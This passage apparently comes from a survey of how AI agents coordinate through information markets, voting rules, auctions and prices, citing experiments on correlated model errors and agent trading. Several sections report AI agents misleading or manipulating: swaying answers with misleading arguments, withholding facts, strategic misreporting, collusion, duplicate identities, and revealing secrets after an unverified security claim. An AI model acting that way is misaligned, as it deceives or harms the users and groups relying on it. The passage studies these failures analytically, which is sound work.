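Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. Qwen3 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, while OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b lost accuracy on four of the five sets. The Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA came mostly from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most, perhaps because they could follow the arguments and still had many errors to correct.

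It is unclear how much of this improvement the trader caused. A model may do better because it answers the same question several times, and a comparison with its first answer cannot rule this out. Gho and colleagues also report up to 8% higher accuracy with this method than with debate between AI systems, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point.

Gho and colleagues used two copies of one model, one of them acting as a trader, rather than a market among independent owners. The trader has no private information to contribute. It also has no money at stake, so it can fulfil its instructions by moving the probability with a misleading argument as well as with a sound one. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they used identical models and assumed good faith. Their experiments are evidence about how to make one model reconsider its answer, but they do not show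 that rival companies' agents would pool what they know.

### Selling information directly

Some useful information doesn't answer a question that a market could settle, or is worth more to one buyer than to others. An agent that has found the cause of a software fault, for example, could instead sell that information to an agent that is looking for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified the difficulty with such sales in 1962. The buyer has to see the information to know what it is worth, but after seeing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay.

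If sellers respond by hiding the content, buyers will offer only an average price. Sellers with valuable information then leave, the average falls, and in the end only worthless information may be for sale. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models this as a game and shows that the problem disappears if the buyer forgets what it saw whenever it decides not to buy. Unlike a person, a language-model agent can forget on demand, if the operator deletes the text and the agent has no other record of it.

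*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) presents the Information Bazaar, a simulated marketplace built on this idea. A buyer agent posts a question and a budget. Vendor agents search their collections and offer passages, each with its full text and a price. The buyer agent reads the offers and pays for the ones it wants, and the marketplace erases the rest from the buyer agent's memory. The buyer agent may then ask follow-up questions based on what it bought. The vendors sold passages from 725 research papers, and the buyers ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B.

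For each test question, one passage was known to contain the answer. Agents that could read passages before buying bought only that passage more often than agents that saw just the titles. The increase was 18% with Llama 2, 17% with GPT-4 and 5% with GPT-3.5. Llama 2 agents that could read first also produced better answers for the same spending. When they saw only titles, their answers stopped improving after they had spent about $50 in market credits.

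GPT-3.5 often bought two passages that had the same content in different words, unless the prompt made it argue for and against the purchase first. Llama 2 tended to avoid cheap passages, as if a low price were a sign of poor quality. The order of the offers influenced all three buyer models. These models are old, and newer ones may choose better. A larger limitation is that vendors could not change their prices or describe their goods misleadingly, so the experiment did not test a market with strategic sellers.

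The marketplace also had full control over the buyer's memory. Between companies, a seller would need proof that the buyer's agent forgets. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), Stephenson and colleagues propose running both sides' agents inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that prevents outsiders from reading or changing a program while it runs. The program releases the contract if the agents agree on a price, and otherwise deletes everything they said. In their model, a seller can then safely reveal an entire invention, as long as it is not too valuable for the hardware to protect. Spending limits and minimum acceptable offers preserve most of the benefit even if the agents make some mistakes.

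Agents do not yet act as this model assumes. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), ten models from six developers answered a buyer's question about an invention. A judge model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary environment, 0.45 when it claimed that the environment was secure, and 0.47 when a tool also returned a certificate confirming the claim. When the certificate check failed, the average was 0.09.

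A failed check made every model more cautious, but a successful one had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16. The bare claim had a larger average effect than the proof, which is worrying because a dishonest buyer could make the same claim. No agent was actually inside a secure environment, and the buyer's message was always the same, so the test measured willingness to disclose, not success in making a deal. Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried protected negotiations in the board game Diplomacy, expecting more alliances, but the agents exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances.

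Even a buyer that reads everything it is shown and reliably forgets it can be misled by what a seller leaves out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show this with an example that could apply to a supplier's reliability. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier will fail. A seller has a report that raises this to 40%, and further context that brings it down to 20%. Under the logarithmic score, the buyer would value the report alone at about 0.31 and the report with its context at about 0.04. The seller therefore earns more by leaving out the context, although nothing in the report is false.

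They propose that, before buying the report, the buyer's agent can inspect offers of information that help it judge whether the report is worth buying, then offers that help it judge those, down to a fixed depth. The agent must remember the information it buys along the way. Suppose it is choosing a meal and learns that raw legumes are toxic but that boiling makes them safe. If it used the second fact only to judge whether the first was worth buying, and then forgot it, it would avoid legumes and miss the best meal.

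Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an ideal buyer, before it knows what sellers will offer, would expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that limits it to information it has paid for. They also built a working server for the procedure. But it can correct a misleading report only if someone offers the missing context. A rival seller would have a reason to do so, but a seller with exclusive access to the information would not.

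## Voting among AI agents

In a vote, each agent names an option and a rule determines the winner. Unlike an information market, a vote doesn't need a sponsor to cover losses or an answer that someone can check later. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes such a vote in a system that improves search rankings. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 see the same information and vote on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change to the code. If they disagree about the direction, a human scientist reads their reasons and decides.

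These three models share one goal, so one idea is better than another even if nobody yet knows which. Agents that act for different users may also disagree because their users want different things. A rule for voting on facts should find the truth as often as possible, while a rule for voting on what to do should treat voters fairly and give them little reason to lie. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that theorems about the accuracy of majorities assume that one option is objectively right, so these theorems apply only to votes on facts.

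### The jury theorem

Suppose three agents have to decide whether a code change introduces a security flaw. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³, or 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such agents, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%.

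The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If an odd number of independent voters choose between two options, and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. If that probability is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards 0% as the group grows. For example, three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

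Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time, but with probability *r* they all copy a single judgement instead of judging independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.8*r* + 0.896(1 − *r*), which is 84.8% at *r* = 0.5 and 80% at *r* = 1, the same as for one agent. Adding agents helps only when they judge independently, so the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − 0.2*r* for a group of any size, or 90% at *r* = 0.5.

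The correlation between votes also depends on whether agents copy separately or all at once. (A correlation of 0 means that one voter's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together.) *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) examines a model in which each voter separately follows an opinion leader with probability π. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². With π = 0.5, the correlation is 0.25, the same as when all the agents copy one judgement a quarter of the time.

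Very large groups would nevertheless perform differently in the two cases. If all voters copy the same judgement at once a quarter of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time. If each voter instead follows a leader half the time, only about 40% of voters are right when the leader is wrong, so the majority is only as accurate as the leader, at 80%. But if each voter follows the leader less than 37.5% of the time, most voters are right even when the leader is wrong, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. The correlation between pairs of agents is therefore not enough to predict the majority's accuracy.

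### Weighting the votes

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. Suppose three independent agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right in two cases. The best agent and at least one other are right with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.756, and the best agent is wrong but both others are right with probability 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036. The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, and the group would do better to follow the 90% agent.

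Bayes' rule gives the weight each vote should have. Suppose that, before the vote, a flaw is as likely as not. If the 90% agent reports a flaw, the odds of a flaw become 9 to 1. Each 60% agent that finds no flaw reduces those odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If both 60% agents find no flaw, the odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the chance of a flaw is still 80% even though the agents voted 2–1 that there was none.

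Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. An agent that is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), its log-odds, and the option with the larger total wins. The weights here are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so it would take six 60% agents voting together to outvote the 90% agent. If the other two agents were each right 80% of the time, their weights would each be 1.39, and together they would outvote the best agent. An agent that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the other option.

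When all the voters are equally accurate, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends only on the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Two of these advisers who agree would provide evidence as strong as the 8–6 vote.

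Log-odds weights are the best possible for a vote between two options if the voters are independent and their accuracy is known. An agent that wants influence has a reason to overstate its accuracy, so the weights have to come from a record of similar questions with known answers. That record may go out of date when a developer releases a new model. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* justifies equal weights by assuming that its three models are near-equals, but acknowledges that this applied to the models available at the time.

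### Correlated errors across developers

Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents make together because their training or information is similar. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using models from different developers avoids these errors, based on the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

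When two models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that covered 71 models, both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

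Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and some answer keys contain mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far correlated errors reduce the value of a vote. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions separately, without discussion. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, ρ, into a number of effective votes:

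effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In the main test, nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correlation between the models was 0.39, so they had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would have only about 2.6.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority | Best single model | Predicted majority if errors were independent |
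|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same, with other texts (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single model is a slightly unfair benchmark for the vote, because nobody could have identified that model without knowing the correct answers. The gap between the actual and predicted majorities matters more. In the main test, all nine models gave the same answer to about a third of the questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong.

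Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy raised the majority's score in the main test only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The weights differed little because the models' individual accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, and such weights do not correct for correlated errors. Removing a model sometimes helped more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair, and removing Gemini raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

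In the three language tasks, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some shared answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity cannot fully explain the correlation, which was even higher on RewardBench, where the answers were fixed in advance. Kohli also estimated that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the language tasks. The models are no longer the latest, but Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect more accurate models to be more independent.

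Models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier studies of human forecasters. The three models would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters by Kohli's formula. Surprising events may explain part of the correlation, because they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

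Giving confident votes more weight may not help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models were usually confident. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few questions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes checking the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers, so that a well-supported minority answer can win.

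### Voting compared with discussion until agreement

Agents can also talk before they decide. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of ending a discussion between three agents. The agents were copies of one Llama 3 model told to play different experts, so they did not differ by developer or user. The models date from 2024, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

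Under four of the rules, agents voted by choosing one answer, ranking the answers, approving as many as they liked, or dividing 25 points among them. The other three rules required consensus, so the agents kept revising a shared answer until more than 50%, more than 66% or all of them agreed. With three agents, two are enough to meet either of the lower thresholds. The table gives scores for the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters. The single agent reasoned step by step. The voting average excludes approval voting.

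| Task | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting works better for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks. Voting's advantage came entirely from the reading comprehension and murder mystery tasks, since the two methods did equally well on StrategyQA. Consensus had only a small advantage on the knowledge tasks, and scores often varied by two or three points between runs. The comparison varied the amount of discussion as well as the decision rule, because votes started only after the third round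 while consensus took 1.4 rounds on average.

Approval voting produced no winner in 59% of discussions because the agents were so agreeable that they often approved every answer. This problem might not arise with human voters.

More agents slightly improved accuracy on StrategyQA, but more rounds of discussion before the vote slightly reduced it. Accuracy rose by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted an answer before seeing the others', and by up to 7.4% with a method that limited what the agents said to each other. These gains fit the jury theorem, since agents lose some of their independence when they read each other's answers too early. An earlier thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), reports much the same pattern, but it also used Llama 3, so it is not a separate confirmation.

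In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern with legal questions. Their agents read articles of Japanese law and decided whether a statement followed from them. Each team was again three copies of one model with different expert roles. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions.

| Model | Best single-agent method | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
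| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Consensus did better with the two larger models and voting with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models find the flaws in each other's arguments, while smaller ones give in too easily. The result counts against Kaesberg and colleagues' proposal that the type of task determines which method works better, since one method should then have won with all four models. But there were only 264 questions, and the two-point difference for Qwen3-8B could easily be chance. Two of the four teams also did worse under both rules than the best single-agent method. As in the earlier study, accuracy tended to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds of discussion.

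### When each voter has different facts

In these experiments every agent saw the whole question, so discussion could spread opinions and arguments but no new facts. Discussion becomes essential when the facts are scattered among the agents. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile", a task that psychologists devised for groups of people. Four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job, then discussed the choice and voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these facts showed that the other option was better.

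Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time. Anthropic ran 400 trials per model, so this difference is unlikely to be chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. A group succeeded only if a majority chose the right option, so a 2–2 tie presumably counted as a failure. If all four agents had guessed at random, they would have succeeded in 31% of trials. Most groups therefore gained little or nothing from having the decisive facts among them, and some did worse than random guessing.

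A vote cannot fix this, because the jury theorem can reverse. If the shared facts make each agent more likely to be wrong than right, adding agents who know only those facts makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The agents have to share the missing facts before they vote, but they either withheld them or did not press them once the group seemed to agree. Groups of people often fail in the same way.

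Telling agents to trust each other more would make them easier to deceive. Anthropic also had agents make a series of decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar. As the source lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent that believes every lone dissenter would do well in the hidden-profile task but badly in this one. The tests used only Claude models, so they leave open whether agents from different developers would share facts more or less readily.

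### Voting on what to do

When users want different things, voting may not identify a best option, even if every agent votes honestly. Suppose three agents must agree on the order of three jobs, X, Y and Z. Agent A ranks them X, Y, Z. Agent B ranks them Y, Z, X, and agent C ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever job goes first, a majority would rather start with another.

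The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options and two or more voters, no method of combining rankings can meet all of the following conditions, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

- The method works for any rankings the voters might have.
- It always produces a group ranking, possibly with ties but never a cycle.
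- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter's strict preferences always decide the group's.

The fourth condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most controversial. The Borda count, a common voting method, violates it. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three agents rank the options X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins with 7 points, against 6 for X and 2 for Z. If the three agents submit X, Z, Y instead, X wins with 6 points, against 5 for Z and 4 for Y. The group's order of X and Y has reversed even though no agent changed its own order of the two.

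The same example shows how voters can gain by lying. The three agents prefer X, and they get it by pretending to like Y least. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that almost any voting rule has this weakness. The usual form of the theorem, given by Endriss (2024) in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, covers rules that always pick exactly one winner without using chance and that allow at least three options to win. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting its preferences, then it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. The theorem also assumes that voters may have any possible preferences, as Bonifacio (2023) notes in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*.

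With three options there are only six possible rankings, so an agent that can predict the other votes can work out which ranking gives it the best result. But the theorem does not imply that lying helps an agent in every vote, or that agents will always have the information they need to lie successfully.

A group can also avoid the theorem's result by relaxing one of its conditions. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option one dislikes can only help it win. If the group instead picks one agent at random and adopts its favourite, no agent gains by naming anything else, although an option that most of the group hates may win.

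Restricting the possible preferences is often the most practical solution. Suppose three agents must set a shared spending limit, and their users want 20, 50 and 90 million tokens. Each user prefers a limit closer to their own figure. A rule that picks the middle figure sets the limit at 50 million. The agent that wants 90 million gains nothing by asking for 200 million, because the middle figure stays the same, and asking for less than 50 million would only lower the limit. The middle figure would also beat any other in a majority vote. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, show more generally that when preferences are restricted enough for some rule to satisfy a set of conditions like these, majority rule satisfies them also.

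Agents that vote honestly between two options can still choose the one that does less good. Suppose agent A's user values plan X 9 points more than plan Y, while the users of B and C each value Y 3 points more than X. Y wins two votes to one. The users of B and C gain 6 points in total compared with X, but A's user loses 9, so the group is 3 points worse off. This can happen because a vote or a ranking records which plan each agent prefers but not by how much.

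Agents could instead report scores, since Arrow's theorem does not apply to methods that use them. But if the group added the scores, B and C would each gain by claiming a difference of 100, and A would answer with a larger number. Arrow saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Companies can at least compare their gains in money. A could pay B and C 4 each to accept X, which would leave all three better off than under Y. Auctions use payments more systematically to reflect strength of preference.

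### Duplicate identities

The result of a vote also depends on who counts as a voter. In the last example, A's user could register two more agents and win by three votes to two. The extra votes would raise the total gain in this case, but they would also win if A's user valued X only 1 more than Y. B's and C's users could respond by registering more agents, and the result would then depend on who had registered the most. Computer scientists call this use of extra identities a Sybil attack. It is a particular danger among AI agents because an owner can easily copy an agent.

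Duplicate voters make votes on facts less accurate even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose one of three independent agents, each right 80% of the time, votes through three accounts. It then controls three of the five votes, so the group's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 80%.

The simplest defence is to give each verified owner one vote, however many agents it runs. Owners must then trust someone to check identities, and a company with many subsidiaries may still obtain several votes. The organiser could instead charge a fee for each account. In the example, A's user gains 9 from two extra accounts, so only a fee above 4.50 per account would deter it, and honest voters would have to pay the fee too. The organiser could also give votes in proportion to a deposit. Owners would then gain nothing by splitting a deposit among many accounts, but the richest owner may control the result.

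Some voting rules make duplicate votes useless. To choose between two plans, for example, a group could adopt a plan if every vote supports it and otherwise toss a coin. Once an owner has voted for a plan, extra votes from that owner for the same plan change nothing. But the rule has a serious drawback, because a single dissenter can force a coin toss when 99 others support the same plan. A market that uses the logarithmic scoring rule avoids this drawback for questions of fact, since splitting a trade between accounts does not make it more profitable.

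Checking who owns each agent also does not make the agents independent. Five companies whose agents all run on one model have separate interests, so each has a fair claim to a vote on what to do. But on a question of fact, their five votes may be worth little more than one. An organiser who looked for hidden duplicates by flagging accounts that make the same mistakes would also flag some that are not duplicates, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer.

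## Prices and auctions for dividing tasks and resources

An agent that must pay for what it takes has a reason to request only what its user needs. Prices and auctions therefore suit shared machines, budgets and workloads, where agents would otherwise claim too much.

### The contract net

The best-known procedure for dividing tasks among software agents, the contract net, can work without money. The computer scientist Reid Smith published it in 1980 as a way for networked computers to share work. The agent that has a task acts as the manager and announces what the task involves, who may bid and by when. Agents that could do the task reply with bids that state, for example, how soon they could finish. The manager then awards the task to the best bidder, which does the work and reports the result. The winner may also split the task and announce the parts, acting as their manager.

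Suppose a software release needs a security review. Agent P offers to finish in 90 minutes and agent Q in 40, while a third agent is busy and doesn't reply. The manager can pick Q without knowing what any of the agents are working on. But if a task that only Q can do comes up ten minutes later, it must wait, even though P could have done the review. An agent may also bid for two tasks in the hope of winning one, and then win both.

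A manager that compares bids only after a deadline removes most of the advantage of answering first. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in 2025, simulates customers' agents that search for businesses and negotiate with the businesses' agents. Microsoft reported that customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering better terms.

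Smith's computers shared a goal and had no reason to exaggerate, but an agent that earns a fee for each task might promise to finish in 20 minutes and then take an hour. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in systems that let agents hire each other. A registry can confirm who a bidder is without showing that it can do the work. An escrow, which holds the payment until someone approves the result, can pay out even when the approval is poor evidence of quality. None of the 12 systems and standards reviewed in the paper fully guaranteed that bad work would be rejected. Seven offered partial or conditional protection and five offered none, although some of those five only handle payments and were never presented as checking the work.

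*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a Harvard system in which agents bid virtual money for the right to take the next step in a task. Agents that help to complete the task earn money, and those that keep taking useless steps lose it and may be removed. On a set of mathematics problems, a group of agents built on Llama 3.1 scored 15.9% before practice and 57% after, compared with 51.9% for a single agent built on the same model. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the design such as the auction. However, the group's lead over the single agent was only about five points, and the researchers have yet to compare groups with single models on equal computing budgets. The agents also worked on the same problem for the same owner, so the system did not have to divide anything between rival users.

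### Paying for the loss imposed on others

In the last example of a vote between two plans, A's user valued plan X 9 more than plan Y, while the users of B and C each valued Y 3 more than X. The majority chose Y, although X was worth more in total. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, chooses X and gives the agents a reason to be honest about their numbers. It has three steps:

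1. Each agent reports which plan its user prefers and by how much.
2. The organiser adds up the reports and chooses the plan with the larger total.
3. Each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others. This is the value they would have received without it, minus the value they receive now.

If everyone reports honestly, X wins by 9 to 6. Without A, the others would have had Y, which is worth 6 to them, so A pays 6 and gains 3 overall. Without B, X would still have won, by 9 to 3, so B pays nothing. The same is true of C.

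A's report affects whether X wins but not what A pays for it. Any report above 6 wins at a price of 6, so A gains nothing by claiming 100. If A reported less than 6, Y would win and A would lose its gain of 3. If X were worth only 5 to A's user, a report of 7 would win X at a price of 6, for a loss of 1. Acting alone, B can't gain by exaggerating either, because it would have to claim more than 6 to make Y win and would then pay 6 for a plan worth 3 to its user. The rule is therefore strategyproof. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because the theorem allows voters to have any preferences at all, while here the organiser can assume that every user would rather pay less and values an extra unit of money the same whichever plan wins.

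When there is only one item to allocate, the rule becomes a second-price auction. If three agents bid 9, 6 and 2 for an hour on a test machine, the agent that bid 9 wins and pays 6, the value of the hour to the next bidder.

Splitting A's payment equally between B and C would let them raise their compensation by lying, though it would seem fair because X leaves each of their users worse off by 3. If B claimed 5 instead of 3, A would have to pay 8, and B's half would rise from 3 to 4. If both claimed 5, Y would win by 10 to 9 and the group would lose the better plan. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if agents may place any values on the options, no rule can always choose the most valuable option, make honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the others report, and keep all the money within the group.

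The money therefore has to go to someone outside the vote, such as the owner of the machine that the agents share. If the group gains nothing from paying such a recipient, the rule can be very expensive. X is worth 9 to the three users, but after paying 6 to an outsider they are only 3 better off in total. The majority's choice, Y, would have left them 6 better off.

### Collusion and false names in auctions

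B and C can defeat the rule by each claiming that Y is worth 10. Y then wins by 20 to 9, even though it is the plan worth less in total. Neither B nor C pays anything, because Y would have won by 10 to 9 on the other's claim alone. B takes a risk, because if C reports honestly, Y still wins by 13 to 9 but B has to pay 6 and ends up 3 worse off. Once they trust each other, however, neither can gain by backing out, so they do not need an enforceable agreement.

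A's user could also manipulate the result without an accomplice, by registering two agents that each claim 7 for X. X would then win by 14 to 6, and neither agent would pay, because either claim alone would have beaten the 6. This would work even if X were worth only 1 to A's user. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction among AI agents therefore needs a check on who owns each agent, just as a vote does. In a second-price auction for a single item, by contrast, a bidder gains nothing from extra accounts, because a second bid can only raise the price it pays. Separate bidders can still collude there by agreeing that only one of them will bid seriously.

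### What prices communicate

A double auction has many buyers and many sellers. In the continuous version, which stock exchanges use, buyers post bids and sellers post asks. A new bid must be higher than the best bid so far, and a new ask must be lower than the best ask. Suppose the best bid is $1.60 and the best ask is $2.40. A buyer raises the bid to $1.80, and a seller lowers the ask to $2.10. If another buyer then offers $2.10 or more, the trade happens at $2.10 because the seller's ask was posted before that offer.

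If each researcher in *Worse Together* had owned a share of the token budget, an agent whose job could wait could have sold its share to one with an urgent deadline. Neither would have had to explain its job or judge the other's. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument for markets in 1945. When a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for it, the price rises and everyone who uses tin starts to save it, without needing to know which has happened. Hayek thought a central planner could not do as well, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular places and moments and never reaches the planner.

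Leonid Hurwicz turned this claim into mathematics. He treated every procedure for dividing goods as an exchange of messages and asked how many numbers the messages must contain. Suppose *n* agents trade *m* divisible goods, one of which serves as money. A market needs *m* − 1 prices, plus the amounts of those *m* − 1 goods that each agent buys or sells. The last agent's trades follow from the others', so the total is *n*(*m* − 1) numbers, or 40 for ten agents and five goods. Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, showed that no procedure that always reaches an efficient result can manage with fewer. (An efficient result is one that nobody can improve on for one agent without hurting another.)

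The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that agents prefer balanced mixtures of goods to extremes and that what one agent uses does not affect the others. It covers only how many numbers are needed to confirm that a set of prices works, and finding those prices may take many more messages. It also does not ensure that agents report their demands honestly, and Hurwicz showed that they can gain by misreporting them in a market with few traders.

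When items are valuable only in combination, there may be no prices for single items that allocate them correctly. Suppose agent A needs two slots on a test machine for a two-stage job. The pair is worth 10 to its user, but one slot alone is worth nothing. Agent B needs only one slot, which is worth 6. Both slots should go to A, because 10 is more than 6. But B will want any slot that costs less than 6, so each slot must cost at least 6 to keep B from buying one, and A will not pay 12 for the pair. Selling the slots one after the other is also risky for A, which may pay for the first and then be outbid for the second.

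The organiser can solve this case by setting a price for the pair, such as 8. With more items, there are too many combinations to price. Twenty items have 1,048,575. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that any procedure guaranteed to find the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices at which each agent would choose its share, and that these prices may have to cover every combination and differ between agents. Even with two agents, the communication required grows exponentially with the number of items. The same is true if the aim is only to guarantee more value than selling everything as a single lot. These results describe the worst case, in which items may interact in any way. Tokens from a shared budget are simpler because they are interchangeable. Most users of machine slots care about only a few combinations, so agents could bid on just those.

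A price also reflects what a user can afford. A rich company's agent could outbid a clinic's for computing time even if the clinic's need were more urgent. One proposal is to give every user's agent the same starting budget in a separate virtual currency. The agents would still need a reason to save this currency, since an agent with no other use for it will bid all of it. Another proposal is to limit how freely money and goods pass between an economy of agents and the ordinary economy, so that a crash in one is less likely to spread to the other. No single company controls that boundary, and each may gain by letting its own agents trade across it, so maintaining the limits would itself require coordination. Both ideas are proposals for future markets rather than findings about existing ones.

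### AI agents in double auctions

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people traded in a double auction, each knowing only their own limit (the highest price a buyer could pay or the lowest a seller could accept). Prices settled close to the level theory predicted. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated his basic experiment with AI agents. The 11 buyers had limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and so did the 11 sellers. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades. Together the traders could gain at most $7.50 a round. The sixth trade adds nothing to this total because its buyer and seller both have a limit of $2.00.

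Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each model. All 22 agents in a market ran on the same model, so they differed only in role, limit and experience. Each market had five rounds of up to 300 turns, and in each turn one randomly chosen agent could post an offer. The table shows the typical distance of prices from $2.00 as a percentage of $2.00, so 10% means 20 cents.

| Traders | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Share of possible gains, worst and best rounds |
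|---|---|---|---|---|
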